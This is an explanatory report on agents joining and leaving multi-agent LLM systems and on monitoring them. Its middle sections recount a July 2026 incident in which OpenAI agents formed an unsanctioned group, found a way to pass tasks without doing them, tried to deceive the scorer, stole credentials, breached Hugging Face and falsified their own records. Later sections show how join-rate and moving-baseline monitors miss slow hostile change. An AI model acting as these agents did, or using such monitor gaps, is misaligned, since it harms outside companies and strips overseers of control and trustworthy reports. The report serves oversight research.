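*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of failures in LLM groups, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), developed from records of 150 runs. Annotators agreed closely on how to apply it, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks for building LLM groups.

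MAST has fourteen types of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the share of each category in an earlier version of MAST, which called the first category specification issues. The examples below follow the definitions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which used MAST to sort the failures it studied. The last column is an inference, since none of the fourteen types refers to an agent joining or leaving.

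| Category | Share | Examples | How a change of membership could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | An agent repeats finished steps or loses track of earlier context | A newcomer never received the history |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information or proceeds without asking about something unclear | A departing agent keeps a fact to itself, or a newcomer guesses |
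| Task verification | 21% | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | The checker has left or never started |

A change of membership can therefore contribute to failures in all three categories, but the shares don't measure how often it does. Many of the failures, such as an agent ignoring its instructions or approving a wrong answer, can happen in a group that stays the same. The three agents that sabotaged one another's work on a shared server also did so without a change of membership, since all of them were there from the beginning.

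*AgentCollabBench* (2026) also studied fixed groups, and its results help identify what a newcomer might disturb. The pattern of who talks to whom explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in whether information survived several steps. The weak point was an agent that combined reports from several others, because it tended to drop a requirement that only a minority had passed on. In a simple chain, no agent combines reports. Recruiting a second source of reports can create an agent that does, so the newcomer might cause information to be lost even if its own report is correct.

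More consultation doesn't reliably correct mistakes either. *CONCAT* (2026) reports that agents that consulted others were misled more often than corrected. In one of its tests, on school mathematics, at least 83% of exchanges failed to turn a wrong answer into a right one. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes exchanges in which both answers were already right.

Another limit is that some studies select only failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts failures in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. A pattern common in those discussions, such as agents agreeing too early, might be just as common in discussions that ended well. Without a comparison with successful runs, finding many joins and leaves in failed runs would likewise not show that they caused the failures.

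### Hostile messages that spread between agents

An attacker could write a message that persuades an agent both to do something harmful and to pass the message on. Such a message can reach more agents when agents can discover one another, and it can spread through delegation between agents that trust one another. Wang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent can get others to take unauthorised actions by delegating to them. Nguyen and colleagues include messages that copy themselves from agent to agent in their AI-assisted catalogue of 193 threats.

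These are descriptions of threats, not reports of attacks. Publicly documented cases of a hostile message spreading through agent discovery or delegation in a working product are hard to find. This is weak evidence of safety, because few systems yet let agents find and recruit unfamiliar agents, and an operator without records of which agents contacted each other might not notice an attack.

Existing guidance only partly covers the danger. Nguyen and colleagues scored sixteen security frameworks against their catalogue of threats, and the highest score was 65%, for a framework from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). The score measures how well the guidance addresses the listed threats, not how well it would stop an attack.

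A simple model shows why recruitment could make such an attack worse. Suppose that each agent that obeys the message sends it to k others, and that each of those obeys with probability p. On average, one affected agent then produces

R = k × p

more. If R is below 1, the message tends to die out, and if it is above 1, it can spread through the group. With four contacts and a 20% chance of obedience, R is 0.8. If a registry lets each agent reach ten others, R rises to 2 even though no individual agent has become easier to deceive.

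An operator can lower R by limiting which agents a newcomer may contact or by making agents harder to persuade. Dismissing the affected agents is not enough if the message remains in a shared file or in notes for a successor, because the next agent to join may read it.

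## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents recruited one another

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but they met on an improvised message board and formed a group without any person deciding that they should.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task in its own sandbox. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

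OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. For that investigation, the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

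### How the group grew

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same internal service to install software. It found a way to leave text there for them, and on the evening of July 8 it posted a request for ideas.

Some other agents found the message while searching the same service for a way around their own tasks. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI unknowingly supplied many of the new members by launching more sets of agents on July 10 and 11.

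The group had no admission step, so an agent joined by finding the board and using it. OpenAI's researchers, not other agents, had started the runs, so a record of which agent had spawned which would have shown about 1,200 separate agents and no group. The figure of 1,200 may include agents that only read the board, because Wijk and colleagues collected most of their transcripts, the records of what each agent did, by searching for mentions of the board. That search returned 1,196 transcripts.

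Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But its members had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained that way. They set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent obtained private data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the result and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents went on to gain control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents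 Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, at least 480, or 90%, took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The rest of the roughly 700 attackers had arrived on the board more recently. The 90% is not a share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, most of which never used the board.

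At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, and by early that day all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. This drop doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped with them.

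### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, so it sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent could then skip work the founder had already done, such as inspecting a piece of source code. In KC and Budathoki's handover experiments, the first agent had stopped before its successor began, but here the founder was still running and could answer questions.

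The successor became an important coordinator, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were directing the attack. These estimates are rough because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

The successor's work spread beyond the agents it assigned directly, because agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

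Unlike a typical orchestrator, the successor had not created the other agents and did not give out most of the assignments. The agents instead developed shared rules that let an agent own a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan.

In one case, only an agent called B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another agent, D, checked how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and left the file alone. This was a sensible way to deal with a silent member, but the rules worked less well when another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none, and went ahead.

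The group also had trouble telling who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages with private keys. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. Like the signatures on A2A cards, these signatures showed only which key had signed a message. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

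### Recruiters, and the agents they pressed

Some of the group's experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make it fail its task. The successor often assigned a long-running agent to be what Wijk and colleagues call a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments. The recruiters moved existing members into more dangerous work but did not enlarge the group, because the agents they persuaded were already using the board.

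Their main argument was that a "poisoned" agent had nothing to lose. They used this word for an agent that had already seen its answer by illegitimate means, because they expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did next. When one agent that had promised to run an experiment tried to delay it by two hours, another told it that the result would save hundreds of others and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently went ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

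Having budget left did not always protect an agent from such pressure. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about giving up its own chance of success. Other agents urged it to sacrifice itself immediately, and it agreed because it thought its chance was probably already close to zero.

Some volunteers ended their own runs. One agent, urged by another, tried to force a reset of its environment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the test. On the evening of July 9, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Several volunteers were running a risky experiment at the time, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the stops.

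The recruiters based their argument on the belief that OpenAI used a scorer that read transcripts. It did not, so it would have accepted the answers the agents had worked out on the first night. Some agents gave up their runs, and hundreds attacked a company, largely to learn about this nonexistent check. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, which may help explain why the belief spread so easily.

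### Why agents joined the attack, and which held back

Wijk and colleagues had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on July 11. It found an average of 3.7 reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
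| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have read about the attack and joined on their own initiative. The board worked somewhat like the announcements in Smith's contract net, except that no manager chose among the agents that responded.

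Helping others was the least common reason in the table, even though the agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The many examples of self-sacrifice come partly from a search for that behaviour, so they don't show how common it was. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and one researcher suggested to the investigators that this might explain why agents acted on requests from the board as if they were instructions.

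Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some doubted that it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the idea. The veto was signed with the same name as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so an agent could object to one step while helping to lead the attack.

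No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, treating the group as the authority.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI staff had seen agents using message boards before the July group formed. OpenAI traces the first board to a training run on May 12, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file.

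| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action at this point |
| June 27 | An alert led to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator access to the software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
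| July 17 | Hugging Face had disclosed an attack by an unknown party the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to ExploitGym, and then to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The main board had therefore existed for almost eleven days before OpenAI began to stop the runs. The rebuild in early July had erased the earlier messages, but agents started new boards within two days. OpenAI says that it trained the research model while agents had access to the first board, and that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised communication.

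The safeguards missed the group partly because OpenAI had designed them mainly to control each agent's connections to the outside, while the agents found one another through a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI also monitored models' reasoning mostly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests like this one. When people did notice a board, the information did not reach everyone who needed it. Leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July.

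### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term plan includes stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on network access, and monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as sufficient reason for escalation, and to train models to resist messages from unverified channels.

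OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this assessment after it knew what to look for. An alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

An episode on September 20 raises the same doubt. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint describes an agent that escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such behaviour but still lacked a quick way to stop it.

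The complaint also claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but disclosed only 27 to the public. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. No court has tested these allegations, and the more than 80 alleged losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks.

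### How far to trust the evidence

The outside investigation covered seven agreed questions and the period from June 26 to July 13, which OpenAI chose. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's response, the earlier boards in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The account of who knew what before July 19 therefore comes only from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the company appears.

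Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The investigators asked for more and eventually had about 1,300. As a check, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the larger set, though not always to the exact action. They learned only after receiving this set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. These all appeared to be small tests, but the investigators might have missed more skilful changes.

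The analysis is a bigger weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that a submission of malicious code to Hugging Face was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

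This affects some figures more than others. The message count comes mainly from searching a copy of the board for text patterns. The figure of 700 attackers depends on what the model counted as taking part, and the table of reasons depends on how it interpreted each agent's thinking. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications in detail.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and limited them to thirty quotations from agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they indicate otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR's copy of the report adds that Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so the investigation was less of a joint effort by two organisations than it may appear.

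Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this worry influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

Press comment was more guarded. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed OpenAI's transparency but wrote that it would be better to be able to trust its people. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) pointed to the missing activity and the use of AI in the analysis, and noted that the case gives no rate for estimating the risk of a future catastrophe.

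### Separating recruitment from the other causes

The agents went looking for help largely because some tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. If agents had been able to report a task as impossible and stop, they might never have found the board.

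But an impossible task can also lead a single agent to break rules. In May, before the first board existed, an agent tried to get around its network restrictions because it could not reach the files it needed.

Weak isolation let the agents communicate with one another and reach Hugging Face. If the sandboxes had worked as intended, the agents would have had no shared board and no outside target. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether well-isolated agents would form a group.

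Working as a group let the agents share discoveries and continue each other's work. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others within hours, and the founder's research continued under a successor with more budget. Members also ran experiments that an agent working alone would have had no reason to run, because the results were useful only to agents still running. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have reached.

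Recruitment may still have contributed less to the breach than the number of attackers suggests. OpenAI attributes the main chain of steps into Hugging Face to a single agent running on the research model. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the group of agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer. Neither account compares these agents with similar ones that had impossible tasks but no board.

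The high rate of joining is also less informative than it looks. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, so their several hundred decisions were not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so the tendency was not confined to the research model, but both models came from OpenAI.

The clearest evidence about changing membership comes from after most of the group had gone. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found stolen access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software service. Stopping the agents without clearing what they had stored had left much of the group's work available to later agents.

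## Join and leave events as monitoring signals

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised two alerts before the main message board existed, one about a scan of the internal network and one about a service that had stopped working. Neither was about agents forming a group. A record of joins and leaves could be used to raise that alert, but only if the record comes from a reliable source and important membership changes can be distinguished from ordinary ones.

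### What to record

A useful record of a join has six fields. For the agent that copied the city's scanned traffic records into a table, they might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | table-reader-07 | Distinguishes it from other copies |
| Recruiter | The orchestrator | Connects it to its lineage |
| Time | 14:02:10 | Needed for rates and lifetimes |
| Reason | Copy scanned records | Gives a reviewer something to compare with its actions |
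| Permissions | Read the scans, write one file | Indicates how much harm it could do |
| Reporter | The harness | Helps a reviewer judge the other five fields |

A leave event can have the same fields, but it names whoever ended the agent's membership rather than the recruiter, and lists the credentials the software has revoked rather than the permissions.

It matters who reports a join or leave event, because some sources are much easier to deceive than others. The harness can report a spawn before the new agent's model has produced any text, so that report doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The harness can also report an invitation, but not what the invited agent does on another company's servers. If an agent finds a message board by itself, the only evidence may be the board's access log.

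The reason field is usually the weakest, because the parent's model writes it. A parent that has misunderstood its task will give a mistaken reason, and a vague reason such as "check the figures" could describe almost anything.

### The Agent Status Protocol

The most detailed proposal for reporting join and leave events is the Agent Status Protocol (ASP), which Gosmar and colleagues published as version 0.1 in October 2026. They report no trials, but suggest that a first one could involve two or three agents. No standards body has endorsed the protocol.

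Under ASP, agents send short messages to a status server run by the operator. The server keeps track of each agent's state and passes every change on to observers, such as a dashboard or an alerting program. There are five kinds of message:

- **register** gives the agent's name, version, abilities and heartbeat interval
- **heartbeat** shows that it is still running, and can include a counter that rises as its work advances
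- **state change** reports a change in its condition or its task, for example from working to waiting for approval
- **floor change** reports that it has joined or left a conversation, or gained or lost the right to speak
- **deregister** announces an orderly shutdown

Registration and joining a conversation are separate events, so an agent can leave a debate and still be registered. The reason attached to a departure can also show whether the agent chose to leave or the convener removed it.

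The server has to report some states, such as "unreachable", because the agent can't report them itself. In one of the draft's examples, an agent that declared a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends its last message at 17:01:39. The server marks it as unreachable at 17:02:04, after two and a half intervals. Each agent declares its own interval, which can be as long as 300 seconds, so the server could take twelve and a half minutes to mark a silent agent as unreachable. An operator who wants faster warnings would have to set a lower maximum.

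#### Whose report counts

ASP also has states for agents under suspicion. Suppose a guardrail, a program that screens agents' output, finds signs that a web page has given the searcher malicious instructions. The guardrail marks the searcher as under review. A coordinating agent, acting for the operator, compares this with other alerts and changes the state to quarantined. If the searcher then reports that everything is normal, the server keeps the quarantine in place. An operator can clear a state that a guardrail set, but a guardrail can't overrule an operator.

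Reports from other agents have less weight. If the checker complains that the searcher keeps timing out, the server shows the complaint next to the searcher's own report and keeps both. This prevents an agent from getting a rival declared unhealthy by making a false complaint. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several agents that agree should be able to change another agent's state. If they could, someone would have to make sure that the complaints did not all come from agents with the same owner.

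Labeling an agent as quarantined does not confine it. The convener also has to take away its right to speak, and orchestrators have to stop giving it work. The operator may also revoke the credential the agent uses to report its status, and the server will then soon list it as unreachable. But the agent could still be running and have a login to the city's shared folder, even though it would look much like a crashed agent on the dashboard.

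#### Gaps in the proposal

ASP's register message is a poor fit for a membership register because it has no field for the recruiter, the reason or the permissions. Developers can add such fields as extensions, which the server must preserve and pass on, but two companies might then record the same facts in different formats.

The protocol could also hide short-lived agents. When agents exist only for a single request, it recommends that a longer-lived program, such as the orchestrator, report for them under the name of the agent they collectively represent. Fifty agents that each look up a date could then appear as one.

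Gosmar and colleagues suggest four patterns that could justify an alert: a burst of registrations from unknown agents, an agent that delegates an unusual number of tasks, a task that keeps switching between working and retrying, and an agent that claims to be healthy while others report timeouts. The draft gives no thresholds for "burst" or "unusual", and it doesn't define "unknown". Because the server must authenticate every message, an unknown agent would presumably have valid credentials but no history.

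### Seven measures of a changing group

An overseer can calculate most measures of membership from the register alone. Finding unregistered agents requires a second source, such as the access logs of the tools and channels that the group uses. If A(t) is the set of agents that those logs show acting at time t, and R(t) is the set in the register, the unregistered agents are

U(t) = A(t) \ R(t)

which means everyone in the first set who is missing from the second.

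| Measure | Failure it could reveal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Join rate: joins per hour | Runaway spawning | A large task that divides well |
| Children per agent: all the agents it has ever recruited | Fifty searchers for one date | The agent is the orchestrator |
| Depth: steps from the first agent | A task that agents keep passing on | A subtask that really has several parts |
| Lifetime: time between join and leave | Repeated crashes if short, a forgotten agent if long | A quick lookup, or a monitor meant to run for weeks |
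| Orphans: agents whose parent has stopped | An incomplete cancellation | Another agent has adopted them, but the register is out of date |
| Members without lineage: no chain back to a person | An agent that found the group by itself | A lost record of a legitimate invitation |
| Unregistered agents: U(t) | Agents started outside the normal spawning tool | A late registration, or a subagent using its parent's name |

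A well-run group should rarely have orphans, members without lineage, or unregistered agents, so a single case is enough reason to investigate once late messages have had time to arrive. Under ASP, the server refuses status reports from unregistered agents. Operators should log these refusals, since they may be the first evidence of such an agent.

The other measures vary in ordinary work, so they need thresholds. These should also depend on the new agents' permissions, since twenty agents that can only read public web pages may matter less than one that can send mail or recruit others.

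### A detector for bursts of joins

Suppose a group averages 4 joins an hour, each independent of the others. The number in any one hour, X, then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady rate. The chance of 12 or more is

P(X ≥ 12) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀¹¹ (e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!) ≈ 0.0009

or about once in 1,100 hours. For one group, an alarm at 12 would go off by mistake roughly every six weeks. A company with 1,000 such groups checks 24,000 group-hours a day and would have about 22 false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, that is almost four hours' work every day.

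Raising the threshold reduces this work but makes the detector less sensitive. The last column below gives the chance that, in a given hour, it flags a group whose rate has doubled to 8.

| Alarm at | False alarms per day in 1,000 groups | Chance of noticing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 joins | 195 | 28% |
| 12 joins | 22 | 11% |
| 15 joins | 0.5 | 2% |

#### Batches break the calculation

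Agents that spawn others often start several at once. Suppose each group adds agents four at a time, averaging one batch an hour. The average is still 4 joins an hour, but three batches are now enough to reach 12. The chance of three or more batches in an hour is about 8%, so the 1,000 groups would produce about 1,900 false alarms a day instead of 22.

The detector could count batches instead. If the batches are independent of one another, an alarm set at six batches an hour would produce about 14 false alarms a day. The detector would miss a single batch of 500 agents, so the operator would also need a limit on batch size.

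Daily routines cause a similar problem. A group that averages 10 joins an hour during an eight-hour working day and 1 an hour otherwise also averages 4 an hour over the full day. An alarm set at 12 joins an hour would go off in about 30% of its working hours. Comparing each hour with the same hour on earlier days would prevent most of these false alarms.

#### Catching slow growth

An hourly threshold is also slow to catch modest growth. If the rate rises from 4 to 6 joins an hour, an alarm at 12 takes an average of 50 hours to go off. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does better by adding up small excesses:

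Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5)

Here xₜ is the number of joins in hour t. The sum rises after an hour with more than five joins and falls after an hour with fewer, but never drops below zero. Suppose the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 12, and the join counts for eight successive hours are 6, 7, 5, 8, 6, 7, 6 and 7. Starting from zero, the sum after each hour is 1, 3, 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12. The alarm goes off in the eighth hour, even though no single hour had more than eight joins.

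This detector takes about 12 hours on average to detect the rise to 6 joins per hour. At the normal rate of 4 per hour, it gives very roughly one false alarm per group every 1,000 hours, much like the hourly threshold. It also assumes that joins are independent, so joins that come in batches would make false alarms more common.

### Why a moving baseline can miss gradual change

The number 5 in the formula depends on a normal rate of 4. If people give the group more work, the normal rate rises and a fixed baseline produces constant false alarms. Recalculating the baseline from recent data would address this, but it creates another weakness.

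Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* with five agents that learned by questioning one another. The agents had 50 questions to answer, including ten whose correct answers changed over time. At each step, the monitor recorded every agent's answers to the same questions and condensed them into one number for the whole group. It raised an alarm if the number was too far from its average over a set of earlier steps.

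The monitor repeatedly raised alarms when its baseline was fixed early in the run, because the agents were learning. Calculating the baseline from the previous 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. One agent then began to replace its answers with a set phrase, rarely at first and eventually 75% of the time. The monitor easily caught this change when it took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the baseline moved with it. In that case, the group's monitored number stayed mostly within the limits even though the other agents' answers became less accurate.

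Helm and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times, using a simple program instead of the language model to save money. At the least sensitive setting, the slow change was almost indistinguishable from no change. They also proved that, under simplified conditions, a monitor with a moving baseline can detect a sudden, lasting change only until the baseline consists entirely of data from after the change. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate genuine learning and catch every hostile change.

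A CUSUM alarm can miss slow growth in joins if its baseline is a moving average. Suppose a group starts at 4 joins an hour, the rate rises by 0.1 every day, and the baseline is the average of the previous ten days. The rate stays only 0.55 above the baseline, which is too little to count in a CUSUM that allows an excess of 1. After 100 days the group has 14 joins an hour, and the growth alone is unlikely to have set off an alarm. To guard against this, an operator can also set a fixed ceiling that only a person may raise.

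Helm and colleagues kept the same agents throughout each simulation, so they tested changes in behaviour but not in membership. Their monitor also calculated the group's position using data from the whole run, including later steps, so it would need changes before it could work in real time.

### Monitors that use more than membership

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing membership events with *LumiMAS*, a system that logs when each agent starts and finishes, along with its tool calls and model calls. They trained it on more than 2,000 normal runs of each of several applications, then tested it on 200 new runs, half of which contained a failure.

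One version of the detector used figures such as running time and token count, another used the text the agents produced, and a third used both. Solomon and colleagues also tested LogBERT, an existing program that looks for unusual sequences of events in a log. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Failure | LogBERT | Running figures | Text | Figures and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 50.6% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
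| Biased answers | 50.8% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Malicious user prompts | 57.2% | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Malicious web pages | 95.9% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 73.4% | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% |

LogBERT did best on the malicious web pages, which sent an agent from link to link and so changed the pattern of its work. It did little better than guessing on invented or biased answers. A monitor that saw only joins and leaves would have even less information, so it would probably miss such failures too. None of the failures in the test was an unwanted join, and Solomon and colleagues did not measure how much the start and finish events contributed on their own.

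The combined detector took less than a tenth of a second per run and caught 77% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged an average of 27% of the normal ones. That many false alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred fails, only about 3% of the alarms would be genuine. A second check by a language model cut the false alarms by about 60%, but even if it kept every genuine alarm, only about 7% of the remaining alarms would be genuine.

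*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents the group as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. The system first maps every connection the design allows, then adds the connections that occur as the agents work. An LLM agent examines these and can intervene, for example by rewriting a message.

In principle, this monitor could detect a newcomer because it would be missing from the original map. But in a group that is allowed to recruit, every new subagent might be missing, so the map would have to include rules for spawning. He et al. report that the system detected unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion in two case studies, of an email assistant and Magentic-One. They leave tests on larger benchmarks to future work, so the case studies show that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

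None of these three studies tests a detector that uses only join and leave events, though other monitors for groups of agents exist. Helm and colleagues use answers. SentinelAgent examines messages, tool calls and the agents themselves. LumiMAS records starts and finishes but combines them with other data.

In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues compare 17 commercial and open-source tools by the metrics, logs and traces they collect. The comparison has no separate category for membership, although a trace of calls between agents might let someone reconstruct part of a group's membership.

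### What the signal offers, and what it misses

Join and leave events take little storage and are easy to read. Gosmar and colleagues recommend a maximum of 16 kilobytes per event. At that size, a join and a leave for every agent in the tree of 364 would take up less than 12 megabytes, and most events would be far smaller. Ordinary software can count them, whereas Wijk and colleagues needed a language model to read the July transcripts, and the model made mistakes.

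The events also contain less private information than transcripts do. ASP forbids prompts, model outputs and user data in its messages, so a hospital could let an outside company monitor its agents' membership without sharing patient records. An agent's name can still reveal private information, for example if an agent called "redundancy-letters" joins a finance group. Gosmar and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn from status data which systems exist and when they fail, so they require observers to be authorised.

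Join events also give early warning, because an agent joins before it can do any harm as a member. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show why early warning is valuable. They ran an agent three times on each of 32 tasks, such as handling refunds, and deliberately introduced a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs. Repairing failures at the end produced the right final result in 99% of runs, but only 50% avoided an unsafe action along the way. An agent that had changed the wrong customer's order could correct the order, but it had already taken the unsafe action. Interrupting the agent as soon as a monitor noticed a problem raised the share of runs without an unsafe action to 87.5%.

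That monitor caught all 72 faulty runs and interrupted none of the 24 normal ones. But it could read messages, tool calls and snapshots of the system's state, and the researchers had introduced the mistakes themselves. The experiment supports intervening early, but it doesn't show that membership events can be used to decide when to intervene.

Much harm involves no unusual change in membership. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks an agent to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call succeeds, and no agent joins or leaves. The agent that erased the florist's records would have joined, done its work and left on schedule.

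The register may also be incomplete. An agent that starts others from the command line may leave no join event, so the group can grow while its recorded membership stays the same. Operators can check for this by comparing the register with the record of requests to the language model, since every agent has to use one. This works if the operator's account pays for the requests and each agent has a separate credential. It won't reveal an agent that runs on someone else's account.

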